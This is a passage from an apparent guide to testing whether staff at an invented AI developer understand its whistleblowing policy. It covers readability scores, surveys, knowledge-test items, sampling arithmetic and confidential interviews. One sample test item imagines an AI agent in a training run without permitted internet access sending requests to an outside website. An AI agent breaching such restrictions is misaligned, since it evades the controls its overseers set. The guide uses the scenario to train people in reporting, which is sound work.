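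> If you think someone has broken the safety framework, tell the compliance team the same day. You can also use the online form, which does not ask for your name.

The new version also has 30 words, but it has two sentences and only 38 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.27 − 15.59 = 5.2. To rewrite the policy, the developer also had to decide what "promptly" meant, which could have been anything from an hour to a week.

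Real conduct codes tend to fall between these two versions. Sharma (2014), in *Ethics Statements on Web sites of Indian Companies*, examined the websites of large Indian companies in 2012. The codes for directors and senior managers, which the stock market regulator requires, averaged grade 12.3 and ranged from 8.3 to 19.1. The companies' voluntary codes averaged 12.4. Both averages are above HCCA-OIG's limit. Sharma describes a sample of 60 companies, but some of her percentages cannot come from 60 (42.5 per cent of 60 is 25.5), so the averages are probably based on fewer companies.

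Sharma also used the related Flesch reading ease score, on which higher scores indicate easier texts. Her two groups of codes averaged 31.5 and 31. Website privacy policies are about as difficult, with a median of 31.8 in 2021 according to *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022). Only 6.7 per cent of them scored above 45, the score Florida requires of insurance policies.

Instructions for raising a concern can be much simpler. *How Readable Is the Information* assessed what British health regulators publish for people who want to complain about a professional. One "easy-read" leaflet from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, scored 88 for readability, a level a child of ten or eleven should be able to read. A company could offer a similar leaflet alongside its full policy.

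Studies of whistleblowing policies have looked more at what the wording means than at reading-grade scores. *How do we talk about whistleblowing?* (Hornby, 2021) analysed texts about whistleblowing in the British banking industry. An article on the same sector, *Can Ethical Texts Achieve Clarity?* (2024), attributes ambiguity in such texts to the difficulty of naming ethical concepts, inconsistent outside rules and the competing interests they must satisfy. It concludes that clarity may be unachievable and perhaps should not be the aim. Some confusion is easy to remove once a checker has found it, but if the article is right, staff will always need someone to ask, however often the company rewrites its policy.

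A readability formula won't detect that a policy confuses anonymity with confidentiality. A report is anonymous if nobody at the organisation knows who sent it, and confidential if someone knows but promises not to tell. Vandekerckhove and Rumyantseva quote one NHS policy that promised, "If you wish to retain anonymity your confidentiality will be preserved." The policy's sentence has a reading grade of 13.4. It could be simplified to "If you want to stay anonymous, we will keep your name secret", which has a grade of 4.8 but is just as confused, because an organisation can only keep a name secret if it knows the name.

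The readability grade would stay the same if someone shuffled the words within each sentence. It also rates short technical terms as easy, so "weights" counts as an easy word even if a new employee doesn't know its technical meaning. The grade doesn't measure the policy's total length either. *Firms address corporate scandal with lengthy codes of ethics, study shows* (Roddel, 2023) describes research in which the ethics codes of large American companies grew by 29 per cent, or about 1,760 words, between 2008 and 2019. At 250 words a minute, that adds about seven minutes of reading for every employee, even if the grade stayed the same.

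### Asking staff to explain it back

The checker can test what readers have understood by asking them to explain the policy in their own words. Doctors and nurses use this method, called teach-back, to check that patients have understood instructions. The nearest measure in HCCA-OIG's guide is whether staff can "actually articulate" policies and procedures.

The participant reads a clause at her own pace, puts it away and answers a question such as "How would you explain this to someone who joined yesterday?" The checker compares the answer with a list of points written beforehand. For the rewritten clause, the list would cover what to report, whom to tell, how soon, and what the company could learn about the sender. The checker records missing points separately from wrong ones because an employee who is confident of the wrong deadline, unlike one who has forgotten it, has no reason to look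 it up. If an answer only repeats the policy's phrases, the checker asks for an example.

Suppose half the participants say the company can't identify anyone who uses the online form. The clause promises only that the form doesn't ask for a name. If staff must log in to reach the form, the system may still record their accounts. The clause caused this misunderstanding despite its reading grade of 5.2, so the developer should correct the clause, or preferably the form, before retraining anyone.

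Asking staff whether a policy is clear would be quicker than testing their understanding, but it is a poor substitute. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), participants rated how well they understood simplified statements about privacy. The average was 7.42 out of 10, although about 5 per cent of the statements received the lowest possible rating from at least one person. Low ratings show which statements some readers found confusing, but a reader who misunderstood a statement could still have given it full marks.

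Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same text. Atta-Doku, Abekah-Nkrumah and colleagues studied 205 nurses at four hospitals in Ghana for *Literacy-related factors and knowledge of patient rights charter* (2024). The country's charter of patients' rights had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 13, which suggests it is difficult to read. Yet when the nurses filled 15 gaps in a passage from it, with four options for each, 87 per cent scored at least 60 per cent. Before seeing the passage, they had tried to write down six of the rights and responsibilities from memory. About 63 per cent could recall only one or two, and almost 20 per cent could recall none.

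A fill-in-the-gap test with multiple-choice answers is easy, because the right word is always among the options. But the nurses' poor recall would be less worrying for a whistleblowing policy, because an employee who remembers that the policy exists can open it when she needs it, provided she can find and understand it.

Examples can help readers understand a policy and choose the right channel. The National Audit Office describes a British government department that added short stories to its policy. In one, a civil servant notices a colleague changing already verified figures for a briefing to ministers. In another, a team faces unrealistic targets, which the department treats as a workplace dispute. The invented developer could write a similar pair of stories, one about an engineer whose team skips a promised test and one about an engineer whose manager keeps rejecting his ideas. It could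 then use teach-back to see whether staff can explain the difference.

### Counting readers without identifying them

Counting visits to the policy page may be an easy way to measure use, and American prosecutors may ask whether a company does it. It can also cast suspicion on employees, because intranet logs often record which account opened which page, and when. Suppose an anonymous report about a skipped test arrives on Tuesday, and the log shows that one member of a four-person team opened the whistleblowing policy on Monday night. Her manager may conclude that she sent the report. If he is wrong, she could suffer for somebody else's report.

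A company chatbot can reveal even more, because employees type their worries into it. An employee who asks "Am I protected if I report that my team hid a test result?" has disclosed what her concern is, probably from an account in her own name. The checker should find out how long the company keeps these conversations and who can read them. She should also ask the chatbot questions from the answer key, since it may be using an old version of the policy.

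Staff are safest reading the policy where their employer can't watch. If a developer publishes it on a public website, as OpenAI has done, employees can open it at home on their own phones. The chatbot can answer any question about reporting with a link to that page and a warning not to type in details.

The developer can still measure use inside the company. The intranet can count visits to the policy page each month without storing the account, the network address or the exact time. The count can't distinguish fifty readers from one person who opened the page fifty times, but a very low count can reveal a problem. If 2,300 employees and contractors open the policy only 40 times in a year, few of them can have looked at it. A surge in the week of the annual notice probably means only that people clicked the link in the email.

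Breaking the totals down by department reintroduces the risk. HCCA-OIG suggests tracking which departments employees' questions come from to direct extra training there, but in a small team that could point to one person. Hiding a small team's figure isn't always enough, because if the company reports 60 visits overall and the published department figures add up to 57, anyone can work out that the missing team made three. The developer should publish only a company-wide total, or combine departments into groups of several hundred people.

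Readers' names may also remain in the search history, the network monitoring system or the backups. To test this, the checker can open the policy from her own account, then ask the IT department for everything it holds about that visit. If the department can find her name, it could also identify a whistleblower who read the policy. The company should then tell staff to read the policy on their own devices until it has fixed the problem.

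## Surveys and knowledge tests

When 9 of 15 employees found the anonymous channel, the hypothetical developer could conclude only that between 700 and 1,600 of its 2,000 employees would find it. To narrow that range, the checker has to question more people than she can observe in person. She can ask them what they think they know or test them with questions that have right answers. Most large staff surveys with published results on whistleblowing have measured what employees think they know.

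### What staff say they know

British civil servants answer such questions every year. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59 per cent. In the typical organisation, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that they understood the Civil Service Code, which sets out the values officials must uphold, and what it meant for their conduct. Only 72 per cent said they knew how to raise a concern under it. Both figures are medians of the organisations' scores, which the Cabinet Office uses so that the largest departments don't dominate the results.

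The Cabinet Office concludes from the 93 per cent that "the vast majority of staff have a good understanding" of the Code. The question can't show that, because an official who has misread the Code will agree as readily as one who has read it well. In the typical organisation, 76 per cent were confident that a concern would be investigated properly, slightly more than knew how to raise one. Some of the confident staff therefore probably didn't know how to raise a concern, which is a reason to be cautious about the other results.

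The Cabinet Office asks government departments to assess their own whistleblowing arrangements, including whether staff know what to do if they come across a concern. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into whistleblowing in the civil service* (2023) found that 13 of 16 departments made substantive use of Civil Service People Survey results in these assessments. The auditors also tracked four of the survey's questions, but all four concern culture, such as whether people think it is safe to challenge the way things are done. In 2022, agreement with that statement ranged from 36 to 64 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of organisations. An employer therefore can't assume that a national average describes its own staff.

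American federal employees have given less reassuring answers. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' claims of retaliation, compares two of its surveys in *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). In 1992, 13,432 of 20,851 employees replied (64 per cent). Two-thirds of them said they knew "little" or "nothing" about what they could do if they faced retaliation for whistleblowing, and 79 per cent said their agency had not specifically informed them of their rights. In 2010, about 42,000 of 71,970 employees replied (58 per cent), and 55 per cent of them agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights.

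Agencies had probably improved, though the two surveys worded the question about rights differently. Neither answer shows whether employees understood what their agency had told them, and the board says it is "unclear how well respondents understand the protections". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that most federal employees had minimal knowledge of their right to protection from reprisal.

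More recently, the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal government, reported that 62 per cent of the federal employees it surveyed said they knew how to report a violation of a civil service rule. Of those, 90 per cent said they would report one, though they may not do so in a real case. One respondent with 30 years' service wrote that "almost nothing I know about these institutions came through official work channels".

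Some cross-industry figures on awareness come from businesses with a commercial interest in whistleblowing. Safecall, which sells whistleblowing hotlines, surveyed more than 2,000 British workers. Personnel Today's *Majority of UK employees would report workplace malpractice* reports that 94 per cent said they would report malpractice, but only 67 per cent believed they knew how. At least 27 per cent therefore said they would report it but did not believe they knew how. Outten & Golden, an American law firm with a whistleblower practice, surveyed more than 1,000 people for *Trust @Work* (2026). A third said that fear of the consequences would stop them reporting problems at work, and HR Dive reports that more than 40 per cent were unaware of government whistleblower programmes.

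The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an independent institute, surveys employees in many countries for its Global Business Ethics Survey. According to the National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, a median of 33 per cent had observed misconduct. Of those who suffered retaliation, 72 per cent said it happened within three weeks of their first report. An employee who waits until after reporting to look up her rights may therefore do so too late. Retaliation may even come before her first update under SB 53, which can take a month. The survey figures don't measure how many employees are aware of their rights.

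### Questions with a right answer

A survey question such as "Do you know how to report a concern anonymously?" measures employees' confidence rather than their knowledge. An employee who wrongly thinks the human resources complaints form is anonymous will say yes, and a manager who feels that he ought to know may do the same. In Merit Systems Protection Board surveys that FEDweek describes, 89 per cent of supervisors and 74 per cent of other staff said they were familiar with the principles that govern federal employment. The supervisors may have known more, or they may have been less willing to admit ignorance.

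Breaking the question into smaller ones helps a little. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* proposed separate items on whether the agency has a sexual harassment policy, whether the employee is familiar with its contents, and whether she is familiar with the formal complaint channels. The answers can differ a great deal. The board's *Issues of Merit* (2019) reports that almost all employees in its 2016 survey knew their agency had such a policy. But the items on contents and channels still rely on employees to judge their own knowledge.

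A knowledge test can use free recall, in which employees answer without prompts, or recognition, in which they choose from a list. Recall is harder, as the Ghanaian nurses' results showed. Employees only need to recognise the address of the anonymous form, because they can look it up. But they must remember unprompted that an anonymous route exists, because otherwise they won't look for it.

Scenarios test whether employees can apply what they know. In the board's 2010 survey, 58 per cent of respondents said that doubt about whether an event amounted to wrongdoing or danger would affect their decision to report it. A question about the hotline's name would not have revealed that doubt.

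As in the accessibility review, the wording should not give away the answer. An employee who reads "Would you use the anonymous online form to report a skipped safety test?" learns that the form exists and that a skipped test is reportable. For the same reason, the self-rating and recall questions come first and the lists last, and the software should prevent people from changing earlier answers.

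A checker who has the relevant documents can use some factual survey questions as tests. The 2021 federal survey's proposed items ask whether the employee's agency has asked her to sign a non-disclosure agreement in the past two years and, if so, whether the agreement stated that she kept her right to blow the whistle. The board would have to rely on her answers, but a checker at an AI developer could compare them with the agreements the company used. If the agreement protects whistleblowing and half the staff say it doesn't, they may stay silent because they misunderstand it.

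### Four sample items

The items below are based on the invented developer's policy, so another company would need different answers. Under that policy, anyone who suspects a critical safety incident must contact the incident team the same day, and the online reporting form has no field for a name.

The first item tests free recall:

> List every way you know of to raise a concern about the safety of a model, inside or outside the company.

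An employee passes if she names at least one internal channel and one outside authority. The marker accepts a description, such as "the web form where you don't give your name", because employees don't need to know the official title. "My manager" counts as an internal channel. The marker separately lists any channels that don't exist or that the company has closed. An employee who names one of these can still pass, but if thirty people name the same one, the company should find out where they read about it.

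The second item tests recognition:

> Which of these lets you report a safety concern without giving your name?
> (a) The human resources complaints form
> (b) The online reporting form
> (c) An email to the compliance team from your work account
> (d) A meeting with your manager

Only (b) is correct. The wrong options should come from mistakes employees made in the accessibility review, since an absurd option makes guessing easier. This item matters because most people care about anonymity. In the board's 2010 survey, 80 per cent of respondents said that being able to report wrongdoing without revealing who they were would be important to them.

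The third is a scenario for engineers:

> It is 7 p.m. on Friday. You are monitoring a training run in which an AI agent should have no internet access. The logs show that the agent has sent requests to an outside website and received replies. You can't see any harm. Your manager is on a long flight.
> Part 1: Whom do you tell, and by when?
> Part 2: The people you told say that the run is authorised and ask you to drop the matter. You still think the run breaks the safety framework. Whom else could you tell?

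Part 1 is worth two points, one for naming the incident team and one for contacting someone that evening. An employee needs both to pass. The table shows how the rule applies to some likely answers.

| Answer to part 1 | Right people | Right time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd ring the incident team now" | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| "I'd message the incident team before I went to bed" | 1 | 1 | Pass |
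| "I'd tell the engineer next to me straight away" | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| "I'd check the logs over the weekend, then tell the incident team" | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| "I'd email my manager so that he sees it on Monday" | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The second answer passes because the deadline in the company's rule is "the same day". A developer that wants its engineers to call within minutes should change the rule before changing how answers are marked. An employee who would only send the anonymous form that evening gets the point for time but not for people, since the form might sit unread until Monday and nobody could call her back with questions. She doesn't have to decide whether the event is legally a critical safety incident, because that is the incident team's job.

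Many engineers will also say that they would stop the run. This answer doesn't affect their score, but the developer should make sure its rules specify who may stop a run on a Friday night. If engineers disagree about whether they are allowed to, that disagreement is a more urgent finding than their scores.

Part 2 should appear only after the employee has submitted part 1. A correct answer names one more internal channel, such as the compliance team or the anonymous form, and one government agency. A journalist doesn't count as either. The marker flags anyone who answers "nobody", because that employee has taken a colleague's reassurance as an order to stay silent.

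The fourth item asks employees to sort situations:

> Can you use the whistleblowing policy to report each of these? Answer yes or no.
> (a) Your team skips a test promised in the safety framework. As far as you know, this is legal.
> (b) Your manager keeps rejecting your research proposals without giving reasons.
> (c) A colleague you trust says that a public summary of test results leaves out the failures. You have not seen the results yourself.

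The correct answers are yes, no and yes, and an employee must get all three right to pass. The second situation is included because the National Audit Office found that staff often raise personal grievances as whistleblowing concerns. It also prevents someone from passing by answering yes to everything. The third tests whether staff believe they need proof to report. Having enough proof was the most common concern in the board's 2010 survey, where 74 per cent said it would affect their decision to report.

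Free-text answers need two markers who work separately and don't know whose answers they are marking. If the markers disagree about more than a few answers, the marking rules are probably too vague, and the checker should rewrite the rules and have everything marked again. She should also try the questions on about ten people beforehand and ask them to explain their answers, because some who fail will have misunderstood the question rather than the policy.

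### What 120 correct answers out of 160 show

Suppose the checker picks 200 of the invented developer's 2,000 employees at random from the payroll and sends them the second item, about the anonymous channel. Of the 200, 160 answer, and 120 of those choose the right form, so the pass rate among those who answered is 75 per cent.

A different random group would have given a slightly different result. If the 160 are a random selection of all employees, the margin of error at the 95 per cent level is:

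1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here p is the pass rate (0.75), n the number of answers (160) and N the number of employees (2,000). The first part of the formula gives a margin of 6.7 percentage points. The last part, the finite-population correction, reflects that the checker has already heard from 8 per cent of the workforce and is uncertain only about the rest. It multiplies the margin by 0.96, reducing it to 6.4 points. The true pass rate would then lie between about 69 and 81 per cent.

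The formula leaves out the 40 people who didn't answer. The pass rate for all 200 would be 60 per cent (120 people) if those 40 would all have failed, and 80 per cent (160 people) if they would all have passed. Neither extreme is likely, but the checker can't narrow the range much by arithmetic alone. Employees who have never heard of the policy may ignore a survey about it, and so may busy employees who know it well.

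She can learn more by following up with the 40 who did not respond. Suppose a second reminder and a shorter version of the test bring in 20 of them, and 10 pass. If the other 20 are similar, about half of the original 40 would have passed, and the estimate for the whole sample falls to 70 per cent (140 of 200). The 20 who still do not respond may differ from the 20 who did, so this is still an assumption, but it is a better one than assuming that all 40 would have done as well as the original respondents.

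A larger sample does not solve the problem. With 343,961 respondents, the People Survey has almost no sampling error at national level, but 41 per cent of civil servants did not take part. If 72 per cent of all respondents would say they knew how to raise a concern, the share among all civil servants could be anywhere from about 42 to 83 per cent, depending on how non-respondents would have answered.

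The effect is even stronger when a company emails a link to everyone and waits. Suppose the invented developer had invited all 2,000 employees and received the same 160 answers, 120 of them correct. The pass rate would still be 75 per cent, but the possible range would run from 6 to 98 per cent, because 1,840 people wouldn't have answered. It is better for the checker to choose 200 people at random and concentrate on persuading them to reply. An outside organisation often can't do this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, for example, has surveyed staff at AI companies but has no payroll to draw names from.

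Some of the 120 correct answers will also be lucky guesses. The item has four options, so a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. If k is the share who know the answer and the rest guess at random, the expected pass rate is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives k = 0.67, so about 107 of the 160 know the answer and about 13 of the other 53 guess it correctly. The same correction widens the margin of error, giving an estimate of 67 per cent, plus or minus about 9 points.

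Non-response adds further uncertainty. If none of the 40 people who did not respond know the answer, 107 of the 200 staff do, or 53 per cent. If all 40 know it, the figure is 73 per cent. Telling the board that 75 per cent of staff know about the anonymous channel would therefore exceed even the higher estimate.

The correction depends on people guessing at random, and they often don't. If everyone who didn't know the answer could rule out the manager and the work email, they were guessing between two options, and only 50 per cent of respondents knew. Some people who answer wrongly aren't guessing at all. Random guessing should spread the 40 wrong answers roughly evenly, about 13 to each wrong option. If 30 people instead chose the complaints form and 5 chose each of the others, that suggests about 5 of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Roughly 115 people (72 per cent) would then know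 the answer, while about 25 would firmly believe that the complaints form doesn't ask for a name. The developer should deal with those 25 first, because they might send a report that identifies them.

Adding a "don't know" option reduces guessing, but only if people are willing to use it. An employee who suspects that her manager will see her score has a strong reason to guess. A checker who includes the option should keep it in every later survey, and should not apply the one-in-four guessing correction to people who were offered it.

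### Comparing confidence with knowledge

None of the questions about reporting in the large surveys described above had a right answer, so the results can't show how far stated awareness exceeds real knowledge. A developer can measure this gap among its own staff by adding one self-rating question before employees see the list of channels: "Do you know how to report a safety concern without giving your name?" Suppose the 160 respondents at the invented developer answer as follows.

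| | Chose the right channel | Chose a wrong channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they knew | 108 | 28 | 136 |
| Said they didn't know | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 160 |

A survey with only the first question would have shown 85 per cent awareness. But about one in five of those who said yes (28 of 136) chose a wrong channel. An annual reminder to "make sure you know how to report" would do little for these people, since they think they already know. They need to see the correct answer next to the one they gave. The 24 who said they didn't know may be easier to help.

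The checker could also include a made-up channel, such as a "model safety ombudsman", in a list of real ones and ask employees which they have heard of. The share who claim to have heard of it is a rough measure of how readily staff claim knowledge they lack. She must tell everyone afterwards that the channel was made up, because somebody may otherwise try to report a danger to it.

### Testing each role

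A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 of the invented developer's 200 covered employees, and perhaps 16 of them would answer, too few for the checker to learn much about the group that most needs to know its rights. She should therefore sample each role separately, for example 100 of the 200 covered employees, 200 of the 1,800 others, and 100 of the 300 contractors. Contractors aren't on the payroll, so she would take their names from the contractor register.

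When she combines the groups, she has to weight each by its share of the workforce. Suppose everyone answers, and 90 per cent of covered employees pass but only 60 per cent of the others do. Adding up the answers gives 210 passes out of 300, or 70 per cent, which is too high because covered employees are a third of the sample but only a tenth of the workforce. The weighted estimate for all employees is (0.9 × 200 + 0.6 × 1,800)/2,000, or 63 per cent. The Merit Systems Protection Board did the same on a larger scale in 2010, sampling some parts of the government more heavily to get enough answers from them and then weighting the results.

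If 90 per cent of a sample of 100 covered employees pass, the margin of error would normally be 5.9 percentage points. If the whole group is only 200 people, the finite-population correction reduces the margin to 4.2 points. Testing all 200 would remove sampling error and leave only non-response to worry about. For a group this small, that may be worth the extra hour of everyone's time.

Managers need their own item, which could describe an engineer who mentions a skipped test in a weekly meeting and asks for nothing. To pass, the manager must say he would treat this as a possible protected disclosure and refer it to the compliance team. The marker should flag any answer in which the manager tells the engineer to keep it within their own team.

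The method of delivery can also affect response rates. Most people in the 2010 federal survey received it electronically, and 59 per cent responded. The board posted paper copies to 1,295 employees of the Federal Aviation Administration, and only 26 per cent came back. Those employees may have been less willing to answer in any form, so the use of paper may not have caused the difference. But a developer whose contractors can't open the company's survey tool should expect a similar gap, and shouldn't assume it shows a lack of interest.

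### Anonymity and small groups

Employees who fear retaliation will also worry about who reads their survey answers. British civil service departments recorded why the whistleblower stayed anonymous in 78 cases, and in about 65 per cent of these the whistleblower feared reprisal, recrimination or victimisation, according to the National Audit Office. Such employees might skip a question about whether they would feel safe reporting, or answer it falsely.

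Many surveys that staff think of as anonymous are only confidential. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey Methodology and Materials* says the board emailed each employee a personal link and promised not to disclose data that could identify anyone. Personal links stop people from answering twice and let the organisation send reminders only to those who haven't replied. They also make it possible to match answers to names, and the invitation should say so.

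Background questions can identify people even without a personal link. According to the Cabinet Office's *Privacy notice*, the People Survey collects respondents' comments, data on how they complete the survey, and characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age, disability and religion. A few such details may fit many people among hundreds of thousands of civil servants, but "woman, over 50, security, joined this year" may fit only one person at the invented developer. The checker should ask only for details she will analyse, and for this test, the role is probably enough.

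An outside firm can run the survey so that nobody at the developer sees individual answers. It can keep the list of who has replied separate from the answers and use that list to send reminders. The firm should also mark the answers, since a manager might recognise an engineer's writing in the free-text ones.

The US Justice Department asks what a company did about employees who failed a test, but if the test is anonymous, the company can't identify whom to retrain. The hypothetical developer could therefore give a named test on procedures to people who approve releases or handle incidents, as part of their job. Everyone else would take the anonymous test and see the correct answers once it closed. Questions about fear or willingness to report belong only in the anonymous survey.

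The developer must also decide how small a group it will report on. If it sets a minimum of ten answers, it adds the results of smaller teams to those of a larger group, as it would with page visits. Ten answers may protect identities reasonably well, but they are too few to measure knowledge precisely. If 7 of 10 people pass, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for their department's pass rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. If a manager ranks teams on such figures, the order will mostly reflect chance. Even very large surveys can contain small subgroups. About 42,000 people answered the 2010 federal survey, but only some 400 said that they had experienced or been threatened with reprisal in the previous year, and the margin of error for that group was 5 points.

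A minimum group size doesn't protect people who all give the same answer. If all 12 people in a team say they would be afraid to report a danger, publishing "100 per cent" reveals each person's answer to their manager. The developer can publish "more than 80 per cent" instead. It should also avoid reporting a team's results every month. If the same 11 people answer in May and June, and a newcomer also answers in June, comparing the two results could reveal the newcomer's answers.

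### When to test, and testing again

A test in the week after the annual notice measures what staff remember at their best, but the developer needs to know what they would remember on an ordinary day. If the notice goes out in January, a test in October gives a more realistic result. Better still, the checker could test 50 randomly chosen employees each quarter instead of 200 at once. Samples this small would reveal only a steep decline from one quarter to the next, but the year's combined result would not depend on how recently staff had read the notice.

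The British civil service kept its 2025 survey open for four weeks from 23 September, according to *People survey results 2025* (2026). That works for opinions, but a few days is safer for a test with right answers, because employees could share them. The checker should also say whether people may look things up. If they may, the test measures whether they can find the answer, which is often what matters for the anonymous form. The Friday-night scenario should test what they already know, so they should answer it without looking anything up.

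Repeat surveys can show a trend only if the questions stay the same. The Cabinet Office shortened its questionnaire in 2025, which changed five of its nine summary scores. It warned readers not to compare the new scores with earlier published ones, and recalculated the old scores from the questions that remained. An AI developer will have to change some items as its policy changes, but it can keep two or three word for word every year to measure the trend and use the others to test new rules. It should draw a fresh random sample each time, because employees who took last year's test have had practice that their colleagues haven't.

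Small changes between surveys usually mean little. If the invented developer's pass rate fell from 75 to 70 per cent between two surveys with 160 answers each, chance could easily explain it. The drop would have to reach about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In very large surveys, even a change too small to matter can be statistically significant. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of staff who thought it safe to challenge the way things were done fell by 14 points at the UK's Department for Education and by 1 point at the Department for Work and Pensions. The National Audit Office found both falls statistically significant, though a 1-point fall would not worry most managers.

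The choice of starting year can also affect whether results show an improvement. Across the civil service, the median score on that question rose from 41 per cent in 2014 to 54 per cent in 2020, then fell to 52 per cent in 2022. A department could report a rise since 2014, while its critics could point to a fall since 2020. The invented developer should fix its baseline before it sees the second set of results, and publish all earlier figures alongside the latest ones.

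## Interviews with staff

In the invented developer's knowledge test, 28 employees were sure they knew how to report anonymously but chose a wrong channel. The test couldn't show where they had got the idea that this channel was right. An interviewer can ask them, and can also notice when an employee names the right channel but adds that he would never use it.

Since at least 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has reviewed whether plants have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise safety concerns with their management and the regulator without fear of retaliation. Its inspection manual is public, so others can borrow from it. Under *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), interviewers ask whether staff would take a concern to a supervisor or enter it in the plant's fault-recording system, what other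 routes they know, and whether they have experienced or heard of retaliation. If staff seem afraid to raise concerns, inspectors can use a follow-up procedure, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), which usually takes up to 80 hours.

The NRC has recently reduced its routine checks. Until May 2026, a team visited each plant every two years and sampled the work environment. The team now comes every three years and concentrates on how the plant finds and fixes faults, and inspectors "may" review the work environment between visits. At a public meeting on the inspection programme, industry representatives cited a recommendation to stop inspecting the work environment altogether.

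### Choosing whom to interview

The checker should draw the names herself, from the payroll and the contractor register. In the follow-up procedure, the NRC has its inspectors choose people at random from the plant's organisational charts. If managers choose the interviewees, they will tend to send people who speak well of the company, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. A head of research asked for "someone who's free on Thursday" won't send an engineer who is working weekends to finish a release, though that engineer's team may be the most tempted to skip a test.

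Managers can also undo a random selection after the checker has made it. If a manager says that three of the chosen people are too busy, the checker should offer those people other times before turning to a reserve list drawn at the same time as the original selection. She should also note who dropped out and who told her. If four of five dropouts work in the same department, she has a reason to visit it.

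A small random sample of interviews can easily miss a department where staff are afraid to speak. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, and 100 of them work in such a department. A checker who interviews 20 employees at random will meet one person from that department on average, but there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that she will meet nobody from it. She would need about 59 interviews to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

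Meeting someone from the frightened department isn't enough either, since that person may not admit to being afraid. If only half the department would admit it, the chance that 20 random interviews bring no admission rises to 0.975²⁰, or 60 per cent. Spreading the interviews evenly across departments helps. If the developer has 20 departments of 100 people and the checker interviews two people picked at random from each, the chance that both people from the frightened department keep quiet is 25 per cent. With 40 interviews spread at random across the company, the chance of hearing no admission would be 36 per cent.

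The NRC also asks inspectors to interview mostly non-supervisory staff, from different departments and with different lengths of service, and to include contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months.

Interviews are poor evidence that nearly everyone knows something. Suppose the checker interviews 30 randomly chosen employees and all 30 know the anonymous channel. The share of all employees who don't know it, p, could still be as high as the value at which 30 correct answers in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

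(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.095

Up to about 10 per cent of employees, or some 190 people, may therefore not know the channel. This 95 per cent bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of interviews. If one of the 30 didn't know the channel, the bound would rise to about 15 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299 interviews with no wrong answers, and a survey is the better tool at that scale.

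A single interview can still prove that a fault exists, such as a reporting link that doesn't open from a contractor's account.

### What the checker promises

An interview can be confidential but not anonymous, and before her first question the checker should explain what her promise of confidentiality covers. NRC inspectors tell interviewees that their observations will appear in a public report, with answers combined so that they don't identify anyone. They also leave a phone number. Anyone who wants the regulator to act on a particular concern contacts the inspectors separately, and the NRC then handles it as a formal allegation.

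An AI developer needs the same separation. An employee who describes a skipped safety test to the checker may believe that she has reported it. A checker from an outside firm isn't one of the recipients listed in SB 53, so the employee probably hasn't gained that law's protection, and nobody will investigate unless someone passes the matter on. The checker should tell her this plainly and offer to show her the proper channels at the end of the interview.

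Confidentiality also needs an exception for urgent danger, and the checker should explain it at the start of the interview. The checker might say, "If you tell me about something that could soon cause serious harm, I'll have to report it to the incident team. I won't tell them who told me unless I have to." Some people will say less after hearing this, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they learned of the exception afterwards.

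The promise of confidentiality binds the checker, but interviewees should remain free to discuss the interview. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from going to the authorities, but it considered the wording itself a breach of its whistleblower rules.

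Employees may worry about what they are allowed to tell an outsider, especially after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact there. The developer should put in writing that staff may talk to the checker about the policies, the safety framework and their own experience of raising concerns, and that it won't discipline them for doing so.

Employees may fear being identified as soon as they receive a calendar invitation. If "Interview: whistleblowing review" appears in a shared calendar, the whole team can see who is going. The checker can contact people directly, let them choose the time and place, and interview enough people in each department that an appointment reveals little. She should take notes by hand or on her own machine and label them with a code number. A video call on the company's system may produce an automatic transcript that the company could read.

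### Alone or in a group

Managers and the company's lawyers should stay out of the room. An employee won't describe how her manager reacted to a concern while he is listening, and a manager who asks her afterwards how the interview went can have almost the same effect, so the developer should tell managers not to ask. The NRC meets supervisors separately from the people they supervise. Supervisors are also worth interviewing because they can describe what they do when somebody brings them a concern.

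The follow-up procedure recommends that each group interview include 8 to 12 people chosen at random from the same work group. It recommends holding group interviews until the inspectors have heard from 10 to 20 per cent of each department or have stopped learning anything new. A group interview takes two inspectors about an hour, with one leading and the other taking notes, while an individual interview takes one inspector half an hour. The checker and her colleagues could hear from 10 per cent of the invented developer's employees by holding 20 group interviews of ten people each, which would take 40 hours of their combined time, or 200 individual interviews, which would take 100 hours.

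Group interviews are good at bringing out shared experiences. If one engineer mentions that a manager laughed at a concern, others may remember similar occasions. But everyone in the room hears who said what, and the checker can't make them keep it confidential. People who fear a teammate will stay silent, and a confident speaker can make one opinion sound like the whole group's view.

Group interviews also can't test what each person knows, because the first person to mention the anonymous form tells the others about it. The invented developer could use individual interviews to ask about knowledge and personal experience, and group interviews to ask how a department usually responds to bad news. The NRC says inspectors need training to lead group interviews. An AI developer's auditors would need it too.

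### What to ask, and in what order

The NRC's procedure suggests about twenty questions, which inspectors can put in their own words. These are six of them, three shortened:

| Question in the procedure | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| "Do you feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation?" | Whether the interviewee will admit to being afraid |
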